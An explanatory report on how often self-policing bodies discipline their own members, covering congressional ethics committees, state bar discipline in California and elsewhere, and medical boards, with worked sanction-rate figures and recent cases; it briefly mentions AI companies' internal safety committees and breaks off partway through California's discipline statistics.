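# How often self-policing bodies punish their own members, and what this means for safety oversight inside AI companies

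## What is a self-policing body, and how can its record be judged?

In the United States, legislators, lawyers and doctors accused of misconduct answer mostly to their own colleagues. Each chamber of Congress punishes its own members. Lawyers run much of the system that disciplines lawyers, and doctors hold most of the seats on the state boards that can take away a doctor's licence. More recently, AI companies have set up internal committees and appointed officers to check whether a model is safe enough to release.

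A self-policing body enforces rules on a group whose members control the body or make up most of its staff. An insider is anyone who belongs to the group or whose career or income depends on it, such as a surgeon on a medical board or an engineer employed by an AI company. Many professional boards also have public members, who vote but do not belong to the profession. Such a board is still self-policing if the profession keeps control.

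### Four kinds of body

Each chamber of Congress has an ethics committee of sitting members. The House dealt with misconduct case by case until it created its permanent committee in 1967, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee on Ethics* (2025). The Senate's committee has six senators, three from each party, under the rules printed in the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Ethics Rules of Procedure* (2025).

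Bar authorities discipline lawyers, but final power over the profession rests largely with the courts, which may hand the daily work to a bar association. Washington State's supreme court, for instance, has exclusive responsibility for lawyer discipline but delegates it to the state bar association's disciplinary counsel, a disciplinary board and hearing officers (Washington State Bar Association, *Learn About the Discipline System*, 2025).

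State medical boards license doctors and can restrict or remove their licences. The boards differ in how far they answer to state government. Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, divided them into three types: independent boards make disciplinary decisions on their own, semi-independent boards have some oversight from another department, and advisory boards only advise a central agency.

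AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. An internal safety body is a committee, officer or team inside the company, or on its board, that reviews development and release decisions. It usually rules on products rather than colleagues' behaviour, so its closest equivalent to a penalty is delaying or stopping a release.

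### Who investigates, who judges, who appoints

People debating whether a body is "independent" often conflate three roles: investigating a case, judging it, and appointing the judges. Outsiders can fill one of these roles while insiders fill the others.

The House, for example, has had a separate office since 2008 that looks into allegations against members and staff and, where appropriate, refers them to the Ethics Committee. Only the committee and the House can punish anyone. The office is now called the Office of Congressional Conduct, and its investigators look like outsiders because nobody on its board may serve in Congress or work for the federal government. However, the board had close ties to Congress, according to the Office of Congressional Ethics (2023), as the office was then called. The Speaker appointed half the board and the Minority Leader the other half, and the private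 citizens on it included former members of Congress and former senior staff.

Those with the power to appoint a board can prevent investigations by leaving it unfilled. The Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Applauds Appointment of Governing Board Members* describes how the advocacy group and 19 others wrote to House leaders, urging them to appoint a board so that the office could conduct investigations. The leaders appointed one, but until then the office could not open a case, so they had no need to interfere in any particular investigation.

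In California, the bar's own Office of Chief Trial Counsel files charges against lawyers, and a separate State Bar Court hears them and can recommend that the state's supreme court suspend or disbar the lawyer, according to the State Bar of California. Since 1989 the court has used full-time judges appointed by the supreme court, the legislature and the governor, according to the State Bar Court of California. The profession therefore investigates its own members, but people outside it choose the judges, who have no law practice of their own to protect. Both the California and House systems can fairly be called "self-regulation", but the term obscures most of the differences between them.

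### From misconduct to penalty

A case has to pass through six steps before it ends in a penalty, and it can drop out at any of them. Together they form the enforcement sequence:

1. **Detection.** Somebody notices the misconduct. This is less certain than it sounds, since a patient who buys an illegal prescription has no wish to complain about it and a client may not know that a lawyer's advice was bad.
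2. **Complaint.** Somebody tells the body. In the House, a person who is not a member needs a member to certify in writing that the information is in good faith and warrants consideration, so an insider stands between the public and the committee.
3. **Screening.** Somebody decides whether the complaint deserves investigation. At a medical board this is often a consulting doctor, who judges whether the complaint describes improper practice at all.
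4. **Investigation.** Staff or members gather documents and question witnesses.
5. **Judgment.** The body decides whether the accused broke a rule.
6. **Sanction.** The body, or a higher authority on its advice, imposes a formal penalty such as a reprimand, a suspension or the loss of a licence.

Under the Senate's rules, a complaint can go through several stages before it leads to a sanction. When the ethics committee receives an allegation, it must promptly open a preliminary inquiry, only to determine whether there is substantial credible evidence of a violation. If there isn't, it dismisses the matter. If the violation was inadvertent, technical or trivial, the committee may send a public or private letter of admonition. Otherwise it opens an adjudicatory review, which outside lawyers conduct unless the committee decides against using them. Opening that review takes four of the committee's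 six votes, so at least one senator from each party has to agree. The committee can then recommend expulsion or censure to the full Senate. It can also order a reprimand itself if all six members vote for it.

The House has separated investigation from judgment since 1989. Different subcommittees now do the two jobs, but everyone on both is a member of the House.

### One body, several rates

A sanction rate is the number of sanctions divided by some other number, and most disagreements about such rates are about which number to divide by. Imagine a body with 1,000 members, 50 of whom each break a rule once in a given year. People notice 20 of the violations and report 10. The body investigates 3 of the reports and sanctions 1 member.

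| Denominator | Number | Sanction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Violations | 50 | 2% |
| Violations somebody noticed | 20 | 5% |
| Complaints | 10 | 10% |
| Investigations | 3 | 33% |

The body's chairman could truthfully say that it punished a third of the members it investigated, while a critic could point out that 49 out of 50 violations went unpunished.

It helps to ask where those 49 went. Nobody noticed 30 of them, and nobody reported another 10. Screening removed 7, and the last 2 ended without a sanction after an investigation. If the judges had punished everyone who came before them, the body would still have reached only 6% of violations. Even if it had investigated and punished on every complaint, it would have reached 20%. Harsher judges would not do much for this body unless it also found a way to learn of more violations. (In real life the steps affect each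 other. People who expect a dismissal do not bother to complain, so lenient judges may be one reason why the complaints are missing.)

Each denominator has a weakness. The number of members is easy to find, but a rate per member depends on both how well members behave and how strict the body is. A rate per complaint is affected by unfounded complaints. If another 90 baseless complaints had arrived in the same year, the rate would have dropped from 10% to 1% without any change in how the body treats guilty members. Rates per investigation are hard to compare because bodies differ in what they count as an investigation. The Senate committee opens a preliminary inquiry into every allegation, whereas a medical board may reject many at screening and count only the rest as investigated.

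Most people want to know what share of violations are punished, but outside an invented example nobody knows the number of violations. Sometimes it is unclear what would count as a violation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Altering House Ethics Committee Sanction Recommendations on the Floor*, neither chamber of Congress had a systematic definition of disorderly behaviour or a code of conduct before Congress created its ethics committees in the 1960s.

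### What a low rate can mean

Suppose an outsider knows only that the invented body has 1,000 members and sanctioned one of them last year. Few members may have done anything wrong. If that is because they feared the body, the low figure is a sign of strict enforcement. Or the complaints may have been weak, sent by people who had lost a lawsuit and blamed their lawyer.

The body may also have acted in ways that the count leaves out. Under the Senate's rules a letter of admonition is not discipline, and the State Bar Court in California can issue private reprovals. Some bodies use diversion, which closes a minor case without discipline in return for the member accepting training or other conditions. Other cases end because the accused resigns. A body generally has power only over its own group, so a resignation can end its power over the case, which is called loss of jurisdiction. The offender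 may then have left the group without any sanction appearing in the figures.

The remaining explanation is leniency, meaning that the body had a good case against a colleague but chose not to pursue it. The figure of one in 1,000 is equally consistent with this explanation and the others.

A high rate is also hard to interpret. The political theorist Thompson (2007) observed in *Overcoming the Conflict of Interest in Congressional Ethics* that legislators who protect their own party may also attack innocent members of the other, which can set off a cycle of accusation. A rise in ethics cases might therefore reflect more hostility between members rather than greater honesty.

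### Comparisons that help

One body's punishment rate shows very little on its own, but some comparisons can rule out explanations. One is between similar bodies with different rules. Every American state licenses doctors, and the state boards differ in staff, budget and number of public members. If boards with more staff discipline more doctors, staffing may be part of the reason. But states differ in other ways too. Doctors in one state may behave worse than doctors in another, or their patients may complain more readily.

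For that reason, it is often better to follow the same body through a change in its rules. Law and Hansen did this with American medical boards, using data on 65 boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. They measured disciplinary actions per 1,000 licensed doctors and examined how each board's rate changed when its structure changed. This removes the effect of permanent differences between states. The method still assumes that boards did not change their structure because of a shift in misconduct. If a scandal leads to both a reform and many more complaints, discipline will rise after the reform even if the reform had no effect.

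The same medical boards' rate of discipline rose eight-fold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, according to figures from their national federation cited by Law and Hansen. Doctors are unlikely to have become eight times worse in those years, so the earlier rate was very probably low because boards left misconduct unpursued. Over the same period, the boards gained more money, more capable staff and non-physician members, while consumer groups and the press criticised them and malpractice insurance was in crisis. The rise is good evidence that boards had been able to do more, but it cannot show which of these changes led them to do it.

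The clearest comparison uses cases where someone else, usually a court, has already established the misconduct, because nobody then has to guess how many complaints were sound. Thompson describes how the House reprimanded Representative George Hansen in 1984 for failing to disclose loans and profits, after a court had convicted him of a federal felony and sentenced him to prison. One can debate whether a reprimand was enough without first having to establish what happened. But courts see only some kinds of misconduct, often the gravest, and a body that acts on a conviction may do nothing about neglect or incompetence that never reaches court.

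### Why let a group police itself?

The usual defence of self-policing is that it takes expertise to judge professional work. Another surgeon is better placed than a layperson to tell a reckless operation from an unlucky one. A second argument is that most compliance is voluntary, and people may accept rules more willingly from their peers. The preamble to Minnesota's rules for lawyers, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, lists disciplinary proceedings last among the things that secure compliance, after lawyers' own understanding and the opinion of peers and the public.

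For lawyers and legislators, the more important argument for self-policing is independence. A lawyer who needs the government's permission to practise cannot easily challenge it. The Minnesota preamble defends self-regulation on this ground, on the condition that the profession makes its rules in the public interest and not for the bar's own benefit. Independence from politicians might also make medical boards stricter, because politicians who receive campaign money from doctors' organisations may prefer weak enforcement. Law and Hansen contrast this theory with a rival one, in which regulators left to themselves neglect the public's wishes and political oversight makes them enforce more.

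Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, defended Congress on different grounds in the Wilson Center's *Congress Should Police Itself on Ethics Violations*. He argued that congressional discipline exists to protect the institution from discredit, not to catch every infraction, and that voters provide the outside check. If he is right, a low rate of punishment per violation does not count against Congress. Critics and defenders may therefore agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether the committees are doing their job.

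The main objection to self-policing is the conflict of interest. James Madison wrote in the *Federalist Papers* that "no man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause", and thought the rule applied even more strongly to a body of men. Thompson argues that Congress breaks this rule whenever it disciplines a member. Members have relied on each other's help and will need it again, so they find it hard to judge a colleague impartially. Their own conduct may also come into question. When the Senate examined the Keating Five, senators accused over their dealings with the banker Charles Keating, the accused said they had done only what other senators did, and the members judging them had to defend themselves. Thompson also rejects the idea that elections solve the problem, because voters in one district choose only one member, while the laws Congress passes apply to the whole country.

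None of this makes self-policing worse than no policing. In the formal model in *Can self regulation work?* (Nunez, 2007), there is less fraud under a self-regulator that takes bribes than under no regulator. The more practical dispute is over how much to leave to insiders, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The case for relying on insiders' expertise is strongest when the task is to understand the evidence, while their conflict of interest does the most harm when they decide whether to open a case or punish a friend. Different people can do those jobs. A later model (Nuñez, 2016) also supports combining self-regulation with public regulation, because the profession knows more about the quality of its work and public regulation gives it a motive to check it.

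## How often does Congress punish its own members?

Formal punishment is rare in both chambers and has nearly stopped in the Senate, where the ethics committee has considered about 2,000 complaints since 2007 without disciplining anyone. The House still punishes members, most recently in September 2026, but many of its most serious cases end because the accused leaves Congress and the House ethics committee loses jurisdiction.

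### Which penalties need a vote of the full chamber

The Constitution allows each chamber to punish its members, and to expel one if two-thirds agree. *Committee Counsel's Memorandum Regarding Sanctions Hearing* (House Ethics Committee, April 2026) reports how many times the House had used these powers since 1789.

| House penalty | Who imposes it | Vote needed | Total by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
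| Expulsion | Full House | Two-thirds | 6 |
| Censure | Full House | Majority | 30 |
| Reprimand | Full House | Majority | 11 |
| Reproval | Ethics committee alone | Majority of the committee | 17 or 19 |

(The lawyers counted 17 reproved members in one passage and 19 reprovals in another.)

A censured member stands on the House floor while a colleague reads out the resolution, but keeps the seat and the vote. A reprimand is meant for less serious violations. The House can also impose a fine, and the largest so far was the $50,000 that Representative David Schweikert agreed to pay in 2020 over campaign finance violations. The Ethics Committee can issue a reproval by majority vote, without a vote on the floor. The committee has five Republicans and five Democrats, so a majority needs at least one vote from each party.

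In the Senate, too, only the full chamber can expel or censure, while a unanimous committee can order a reprimand.

Not counting reprovals, the House has punished members 47 times in 237 years, or about once every five years. Most of the censures did not start with the ethics committee, which has recommended only 19 sanctions since its creation in 1967: four expulsions, four censures and 11 reprimands. The House does not always follow the committee's recommendations. In 1978 the House reduced a recommended censure to a reprimand. In 1983 the committee recommended reprimands for two members who had sexual relationships with 17-year-old House pages, and the House censured them instead.

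Censures have become more common in recent years, partly because some members use them to score political points, according to Roll Call's *Rep. Chuck Edwards censured by House after harassment probe* (2026). In 2025, for example, the House censured Representative Al Green for an outburst during a presidential address. The rise in censures is therefore weak evidence that the House has become stricter about ethics.

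Expulsions are harder to explain as politics, because two-thirds of the House has to agree. The first three were for treason, the last of them in 1861. The next came in 1980, when the House expelled Michael Myers after a court convicted him of bribery. James Traficant followed in 2002, also after a conviction. The House expelled George Santos in 2023, when he had been indicted but not yet convicted. The committee had done its own investigation and published a long account of his false campaign reports and personal spending of campaign money.

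### What happened to the Senate's complaints in 2025

The Senate committee's six members are James Lankford, the Republican chairman, Christopher Coons, the Democratic vice chairman, and Senators Risch, Fischer, Schatz and Shaheen. They say very little about individual cases, but a 2007 law obliges the committee to publish yearly totals. The Congressional Record (2026) has the figures for 2025:

| Step | Alleged violations |
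|---|---|
| Received in 2025 | 181 |
| Carried over from earlier years | 5 |
| Dismissed: outside the committee's authority, or no violation even if true | 150 |
| Dismissed: too few facts | 10 |
| Preliminary inquiry | 27 |
| Dismissed after a preliminary inquiry | 18 |
| Adjudicatory review | 0 |
| Private or public letter of admonition | 0 |
| Disciplinary sanction | 0 |

(The two early dismissals and the inquiries add up to 187, one more than the number of allegations, so the committee probably counted one of them twice.)

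The committee discards most allegations before a preliminary inquiry, although the Senate's rules read as though every allegation gets one. The 27 inquiries included all five older cases, so only 22 of the 181 new allegations, or 12%, received one.

It is tempting to conclude that the committee dismissed 150 allegations for lack of jurisdiction, and NOTUS's *The Senate Ethics Committee Once Again Finds Nothing to Sanction* (2026) described them that way. But the committee's category is wider. It combines allegations about matters over which the committee has no authority with allegations that would not amount to a violation even if every word were true. A complaint about a state governor would belong to the first group, and a complaint that a senator voted the wrong way would belong to the second. The committee does not publish separate numbers, so nobody outside it knows how many failed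 on jurisdiction alone. (Loss of jurisdiction over a departing senator is a separate matter.)

The figures were similar in 2024, when the committee dismissed 142 of 158 alleged violations in this combined category, according to NOTUS's *The Senate Has an 18-Year Perfect Ethics Streak, Says the Senate*.

Many of the 150 complaints may have been baseless, since anyone can file one and many people who are angry with a senator don't know what the committee's rules cover. But the committee doesn't describe any of the complaints, so an outsider can't tell a baseless one from a sound one that senators preferred to avoid.

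The 18 later dismissals are more interesting because those allegations had survived screening. The committee again counts cases without substantial merit together with cases in which the violation was inadvertent, technical or trivial, so some of the 18 senators or staff may have broken a rule. The committee reported no outcome for the other nine inquiries and could continue them in 2026.

### How much does the Senate committee do in private?

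NOTUS counted 2,007 complaints in the committee's records since 2007 and no disciplinary sanctions. Lankford responded that the committee does act, but "in a private way", so that cases are not used for political advantage. He thinks the members hold each other to account and that the equal split between the parties forces them to work through hard decisions together.

Privacy spares innocent senators the damage of a public accusation and gives their opponents less reason to file complaints for show. But this defence has limits, because the committee's annual totals include private letters of admonition as well as public ones, and the total for 2025 was zero. Anything the committee did in private that year was therefore milder than a letter of admonition.

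The committee also spends much of its time on prevention. In 2025 its staff answered about 13,000 requests for advice by telephone and email, and the committee wrote about 1,000 advisory letters, most of them about travel and gifts. Senators who ask first may break fewer rules, which would be a good reason for a low number of sanctions. These totals don't show how many violations the advice prevented.

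Public letters of admonition are rare enough to make the news. In 2023 the committee admonished Senator Lindsey Graham for soliciting contributions to Herschel Walker's Senate campaign while in a Senate office building, where federal law forbids it. The committee took no further action, and the letter does not count as a sanction.

The same is true of a letter sent to Senator Jim Justice in November 2026 for filing his annual financial disclosure late (Raw Story, *GOP senator hit with rare Senate ethics rebuke*, 2026). Kimmins (2026), in *Rule-Breaking Republican Hit With Historic Censure*, wrote that Justice was the first lawmaker cited since the modern disclosure rules began about half a century ago. Despite that headline, the Senate did not censure Justice, because a censure requires a floor vote.

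Late disclosures are a useful test because the public can often see the violation without the committee's help. NOTUS reported that Senator Markwayne Mullin twice broke stock disclosure rules in the summer of 2025, on trades worth millions of dollars. The committee sent no letter to anyone that year. It may have considered the lapses technical, but the Justice letter suggests that it can publicly rebuke a member for filing late when it chooses to.

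The committee also clears people. In June 2026 it told Senator Ruben Gallego that it "did not find evidence" for a House Republican's April allegations of sexual misconduct and campaign finance violations. Gallego's office made the finding public, according to Axios' *Senate Ethics drops misconduct inquiry into Gallego* (2026). Because the process is so private, senators can publicize being cleared and keep private warnings to themselves.

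The hardest case for the committee is that of Bob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, because a jury convicted him of federal bribery charges in 2024. The committee was conducting an adjudicatory review, its most serious kind of proceeding, when he resigned that August. It then issued a three-paragraph statement saying it had lost jurisdiction. Menendez went to prison without any formal punishment from the Senate.

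This was partly a result of policy. Absent special circumstances, the committee defers to an active criminal investigation or prosecution to avoid interfering with it. That is sensible if the senator stays in office through the trial and the committee then takes up the case. But if the senator resigns soon after the verdict, the committee can no longer use the evidence it waited for. Menendez's case is therefore good evidence that the Senate's procedure can fail to produce a sanction even when the facts are clear, though it does little to show that senators thought bribery acceptable.

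### How a House case proceeds

The House committee's chairman is Michael Guest, a Republican from Mississippi, and its senior Democrat is Mark DeSaulnier of California. A case can begin with a complaint from a member, an outsider's complaint that a member has certified, a referral from the Office of Congressional Conduct, the committee's own decision to investigate, or an order from the full House. Until 1997, the public could file complaints without a member's help under certain conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Congressional Rules of Conduct* (2015).

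If the committee wants a full investigation, it sets up an investigative subcommittee, which can include representatives from a reserve pool who do not sit on the ethics committee. The subcommittee may then adopt a Statement of Alleged Violations, a list of formal charges. Committee members who took no part in the investigation form a second subcommittee, hold a hearing and decide whether the committee's lawyers have proved each charge by clear and convincing evidence. After that, the whole committee decides what penalty to recommend, and the House votes on it.

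Many cases end long before the last of these steps. A member can shorten the process by admitting the charges. Schweikert, for example, admitted 11 violations and received a reprimand and a fine. The committee had considered recommending censure but chose the lighter penalty largely because he accepted responsibility and agreed to pay the fine.

### The Office of Congressional Conduct

The Office is the one part of the process that outsiders run. Any member of the public can send it an allegation. If its board opens a review, the case goes through a preliminary phase and, if the board continues, a second one. The board then sends the case to the ethics committee and recommends either further review or dismissal.

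The Office of Congressional Conduct's *First Quarter 2026 Report* (2026) covers the current Congress from January 2025 to March 2026. The board began 18 preliminary reviews in that time, ended six of them early and moved 12 to the second phase. It sent the committee four cases for further review and three with a recommendation to dismiss. It sent an eighth without a recommendation because the committee had asked it to stop its work and hand over the case. The four cases sent for further review were 22% of the reviews begun, although some of the other cases were still open.

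The Office received 3,357 messages from the public in the first three months of 2026 and began five reviews. The messages include ordinary questions about procedure, so these figures don't show what share of complaints led to a review.

The Senate has no such office. Senators voted down proposals for one in 2006 and January 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1997, a House task force had also rejected the use of private citizens, partly because it thought they would interfere with the chamber's constitutional duty to discipline its own members and that sitting members better understood House practices.

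The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that has lobbied for the Office, put the two chambers side by side. The Campaign Legal Center's *Congressional Ethics Enforcement* gives these totals for 2009 to 2023, to which percentages of each body's investigations have been added here:

| | Senate committee | House's outside office |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 195 | 249 |
| Dismissals | 109 (56%) | 132 (53%) |
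| Violations | 6 (3%) | 106 (43%) |
| Public reports | 7 (4%) | 112 (45%) |

The two violation counts are far apart but not directly comparable, because "violation" means something different in each column. The Office can only conclude that a case deserves the House committee's attention. Its referral is not a sanction, and the committee may look at the same evidence and disagree. The Senate committee's six violations are final decisions, but if NOTUS's count is right, none resulted in a disciplinary sanction. A fair comparison would follow the Office's 106 cases through the House committee and count the resulting penalties.

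The Senate committee's annual totals include unfinished inquiries from earlier years, so adding up the totals probably counts some cases twice. Correcting for that would raise the Senate's rate a little, but six would still be a very small number.

The comparison is stronger evidence about openness. The two bodies dismissed a similar share of their cases, so the Office was not just pursuing everything that came in, yet it produced 112 public reports to the Senate committee's seven. Voters are much more likely to be able to read the evidence against their representative than against their senators, whether or not the House punishes anyone.

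### Three resignations in April 2026

Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick, a Florida Democrat, entered the House in January 2022 after a special election and spent most of her time there under investigation. The Office referred allegations about her to the committee. Over two years the committee's investigators issued 59 subpoenas, interviewed 28 witnesses and reviewed more than 33,000 pages of documents. In December 2025 they adopted 27 charges against her.

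The charges against Cherfilus-McCormick mostly concerned money from her parents' healthcare company. On 27 March 2026 the adjudicatory subcommittee found 25 of them proved. It concluded that she had moved the company's funds into her campaign, including nearly $200,000 in direct corporate contributions, and had received more than $2.8 million from the campaign as "loan repayments". The campaign's reports omitted over $300,000 of those repayments. The subcommittee also found that she had filed late or inaccurate financial disclosures and had done special favours for allies who wanted federal funding for local projects.

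The committee scheduled a hearing for 21 April to decide what penalty to recommend. In a memorandum on precedents sent four days earlier, its lawyers compared her conduct to that of Santos and wrote that no previous member's case had involved so much money. Another representative was already pressing for a vote to expel her.

The hearing never took place because Cherfilus-McCormick announced her resignation online four minutes before it was due to begin, according to Roll Call's *Cherfilus-McCormick resigns minutes before sanctions hearing*. Guest told the committee that it had lost jurisdiction, and later declined to say what penalty the committee would have recommended. The case therefore does not count as a House sanction, even though the two-year investigation led to 25 proved charges.

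Cherfilus-McCormick objected that she could not defend herself properly before the committee while facing a criminal trial, which a court had postponed until 2027. She denies the criminal charges. Her objection has some force, since anything a member tells the committee could help prosecutors. But if a committee always waited for the courts, members would often leave office before it could judge them, as Menendez did in the Senate.

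Two other members had resigned the week before, Texas Republican Tony Gonzales and California Democrat Eric Swalwell. Former staff had accused both of sexual misconduct. The Office's board had referred the Gonzales case on 4 March, and the committee set up an investigative subcommittee eight days later. Gonzales resigned on 14 April. Colleagues were preparing to try to expel both men, according to KJLH's *House Ethics Committee urges victims of sexual misconduct to contact them*, and the committee's inquiries ended when the two men resigned.

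Guest presented the resignations as a success and hoped they would show that the House holds its members to account. In one sense he is right, because losing a seat hurts a member more than censure does, and all three resigned while they were under investigation and colleagues were trying to expel them. If those pressures drove them out, the House enforced its rules without recording a sanction.

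Resignation is still a poor substitute for a judgment. Gonzales and Swalwell left before the committee had established what they did, so neither they nor their accusers got an answer from it. The committee also lost its chance to recommend a fine for Cherfilus-McCormick. In September, a bipartisan group responded to her case by introducing a bill that would take pensions away from members found guilty of ethics violations (Green, 2026, *Bipartisan group introduces bill to strip pensions of embattled members*).

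### How many cases end because the member leaves?

On 20 April, the day before the cancelled hearing, the committee defended its record on sexual misconduct and enclosed a chart of past cases. The chart, the House Ethics Committee's *Publicly Disclosed Investigative Matters involving Alleged Sexual Misconduct by Members* (2026), covers 28 matters from 1976 to April 2026. They ended as follows:

- In 13, or 46%, the committee lost jurisdiction over the accused member.
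- In seven, it or its staff reported sexual misconduct violations.
- In seven, it published a report or statement without finding any such violation.
- One was still open.

Two of the 13 cases are less clear-cut. The committee lost jurisdiction over Mark Foley, who was accused of misconduct involving House pages, but still published a report on the affair. In Gary Condit's case, it had first deferred to law enforcement.

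Departures have been more common lately. Of the 15 matters since 2017, eight ended in loss of jurisdiction and only two in a finding of sexual misconduct. The House Ethics Committee's *Statement of the Committee on Ethics Regarding Sexual Misconduct and Workplace Rights* (2026) describes the committee's approach since 2017 as more aggressive and reports that it opened 20 investigations in that period, so at least five are missing from the public chart. The committee says it publishes its findings whenever it substantiates an allegation, which would mean that none of the missing cases had led to such a finding by April.

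Even a finding of a violation does not guarantee a penalty. Of the seven members found to have committed violations, the House censured two, the committee reproved two, and two resigned. The seventh, Gus Savage, was the subject of a critical public report in 1990.

The chart leaves out cases that never reached the committee. Committee members believe such cases probably exist, and say their greatest difficulty is persuading vulnerable witnesses to come forward. They cite this difficulty to justify keeping interview transcripts secret. Their argument is stronger than Lankford's general case for privacy, because a young employee who accuses a representative may have a career to lose, and this secrecy protects the witness at least as much as the accused.

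The same pattern appears outside sexual misconduct. The House Ethics Committee's lawyers found nearly three dozen matters in which members also faced criminal investigations or trials. In most, the member left before the committee had decided whether a violation occurred. The lawyers named 30 such members, of whom 20 had resigned and nine had reached the end of their terms. They did not say how the other, Condit, left. These cases often had the best evidence, so the House's sanction count omits some of its worst offenders. Courts still convicted and imprisoned several of the members who left.

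### Decisions since August 2026

One recent case did reach a vote. In August the committee recommended that the House censure Chuck Edwards, a North Carolina Republican, after investigating his treatment of two former staff members. Edwards disputed the findings but gave up his right to a public hearing, which let the committee send its recommendation to the House sooner. On 1 September the House censured him for sexual harassment by 413 votes to 2. Edwards had already abandoned his campaign for re-election, but he planned to serve out his term.

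The near-unanimous vote shows that members will condemn a colleague once a case reaches them, but they disagreed about whether the penalty was enough. Roll Call quoted Representative Teresa Leger Fernández, who complained that Edwards would face two minutes of embarrassment on the floor for two years of harassment. She wanted the rules to allow heavier penalties, such as the loss of committee seats.

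On 19 November the committee changed its own rules to speed up investigations and make them more open. Four days later it published findings against three members who were about to leave Congress, and recommended no House sanction for any of them. Santaliz (2026), in *House Ethics finds misconduct by three outgoing lawmakers*, summarised the cases:

- **Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.** The committee found that Gomez had made sexual contact with a House employee without her consent. It thought the full House should consider the case, but said there was too little time left to pursue an adequate sanction. Gomez disputed the findings, said the encounters were consensual, and resigned with effect from 1 December.
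- **Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican.** Collins's office had improperly paid a woman who was in a relationship with his chief of staff, Brandon Phillips. The committee found no evidence that Collins had been directly involved in hiring her, but faulted his supervision. He agreed to a settlement that returns $2,880 to the Treasury.
- **Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican.** The committee found that Nehls had broken campaign finance law, but could not determine whether he did so knowingly. It also criticised him for delaying the investigation and had needed a subpoena to get his testimony.

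In these cases, unlike the April resignations, the committee finished its work and published it. Gomez resigned after the report, so his resignation could not prevent a finding, and voters and future employers can read the committee's conclusions. Whether the House could punish him still depended on timing.

The committee lost jurisdiction over Phillips when Collins dismissed him in May. It dropped him as a subject of its investigation because he no longer worked for the House (Mitchell, 2026, *Former aide to Mike Collins dropped from House Ethics probe*), but it could still demand his evidence about Collins. When Phillips failed to comply with a subpoena, the committee asked the House to hold him in contempt of Congress.

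## How often do bar authorities discipline lawyers?

California disciplined 154 of its roughly 278,000 licensed lawyers in the year to June 2025, or about one in 1,800. A national survey in 2019 found a higher rate, about one in 500. Of the 154 lawyers disciplined in California, 69 lost their licences. Bar authorities use this penalty, their heaviest, far more readily than Congress uses its own. But the California bar's prosecutors close almost nine in ten cases without taking any action. The bar took no public action against Thomas Girardi, a famous trial lawyer, for four decades, despite opening 205 disciplinary matters about him.

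### Who runs lawyer discipline

Each state has its own system for disciplining lawyers, usually under its highest court. In more than 20 states, including Mississippi, the disciplinary office sits inside the bar association, according to The Practice's *After the Complaint* (2026). Colorado's office belongs to the state supreme court, and New York's to the appellate courts. Massachusetts and California have hybrid systems. In Massachusetts, one body investigates and prosecutes lawyers, another judges them, and the state's highest court supervises both.

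Lawyers do most of the judging, even where a court is in charge of discipline. A Massachusetts hearing committee has two lawyers and one public member. In Mississippi, a judge and two lawyers hear any case that could end in suspension or disbarment.

### How a complaint becomes a sanction

Screening usually starts with an intake office that takes calls and letters from unhappy clients. The Massachusetts office handled 3,773 complaints in 2025 and referred about 5% (roughly 190) for formal investigation.

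That share is less alarming than it sounds, because many clients want a returned phone call or an explanation, not a punishment. Melissa Scott, the Mississippi Bar's general counsel, told The Practice that some clients don't understand what their lawyer is telling them, and that her intake staff can explain it. Her office received 516 complaints in 2024–25, of which 23% concerned communication and 12% neglect.

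If a complaint survives screening, the office normally asks the lawyer for an explanation. It can then drop the case, offer diversion or investigate further. In Massachusetts, prosecutors file charges if they find evidence of serious misconduct, and the hearing committee listens to witnesses in a session the public can watch online. Mississippi's disciplinary committee can issue private and public reprimands without a trial. Appealing may make a private case public, which gives Mississippi lawyers a good reason to accept a private reprimand.

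California's prosecutors must prove their charges by clear and convincing evidence, as Fullerton Observer's *Five California Attorneys Face Disbarment and Suspensions* (2026) explains. The House uses the same standard. The State Bar Court's review department can overturn its hearing department's decision, and the supreme court can overrule both.

The case of Drexel Bradshaw shows how long discipline can take. Prosecutors charged him in 2016 with misusing his position as trustee for an elderly client. Bradshaw secretly controlled a construction company and had the trust pay it about $150,000 for repairs. The hearing department recommended disbarment, but in 2018 the review department cleared him of all charges. The supreme court sent the case back, and in 2023 the review department recommended a six-month suspension. In July 2025 the supreme court disbarred him, nine years after the charges.

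### California's cases in the year to June 2025

The bar opened a record 21,205 cases that year, 17% more than the year before, according to the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The 154 disciplined lawyers equal 0.7% of that number, but the ratio means very little. Several clients may complain about one lawyer, and the 154 lawyers accounted for 398 cases. Another 1,223 cases concerned people who were not lawyers.

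Most of the sanctions also came from complaints made in earlier years. Cases that ended in disbarment took an average of 1,181 days, more than three years, so many of the lawyers disbarred that year had first come to the bar's attention around 2021.

It is more useful to ask what prosecutors did with the cases they finished. The following figures leave out criminal convictions, unauthorised practice of law and a few smaller categories:

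| Prosecutors' decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 16,594 | 87% |
| Referral to another agency | 310 | 2% |
| Warning, diversion or other step short of discipline | 1,738 | 9% |
| Charges or an agreed penalty filed in the State Bar Court | 330 | 2% |

The State Bar Court finished 345 cases of the same types that year and imposed discipline in 292 of them, or 85%. Most complaints therefore end before a judge sees them, and stricter judges could add few sanctions. The figures can't show how many of the 16,594 complaints were valid.

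Felony convictions are a better test, because a criminal court has already established the misconduct. Over the six years to June 2025, the State Bar Court finished 152 felony cases. It disbarred the lawyer in 95 of them and imposed a lighter sanction in 40, so 89% ended in a sanction. Only three ended because the lawyer resigned. By contrast, most of the House members who faced criminal cases left office before the ethics committee reached a decision. California's bar treats a resignation with charges pending as a separate case, so a lawyer can't end the matter just by announcing a resignation.

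### Why California disciplines fewer lawyers than before

The number of disciplined lawyers fell from 229 to 154 in one year and has halved since 2020, when it was 317. Complaints rose by 28% over those five years.

| Penalty | Lawyers, year to June 2024 | Lawyers, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disbarment | 68 | 69 |
| Probation with actual suspension | 85 | 58 |
| Probation with stayed suspension | 33 | 11 |
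| Public reproval | 29 | 13 |
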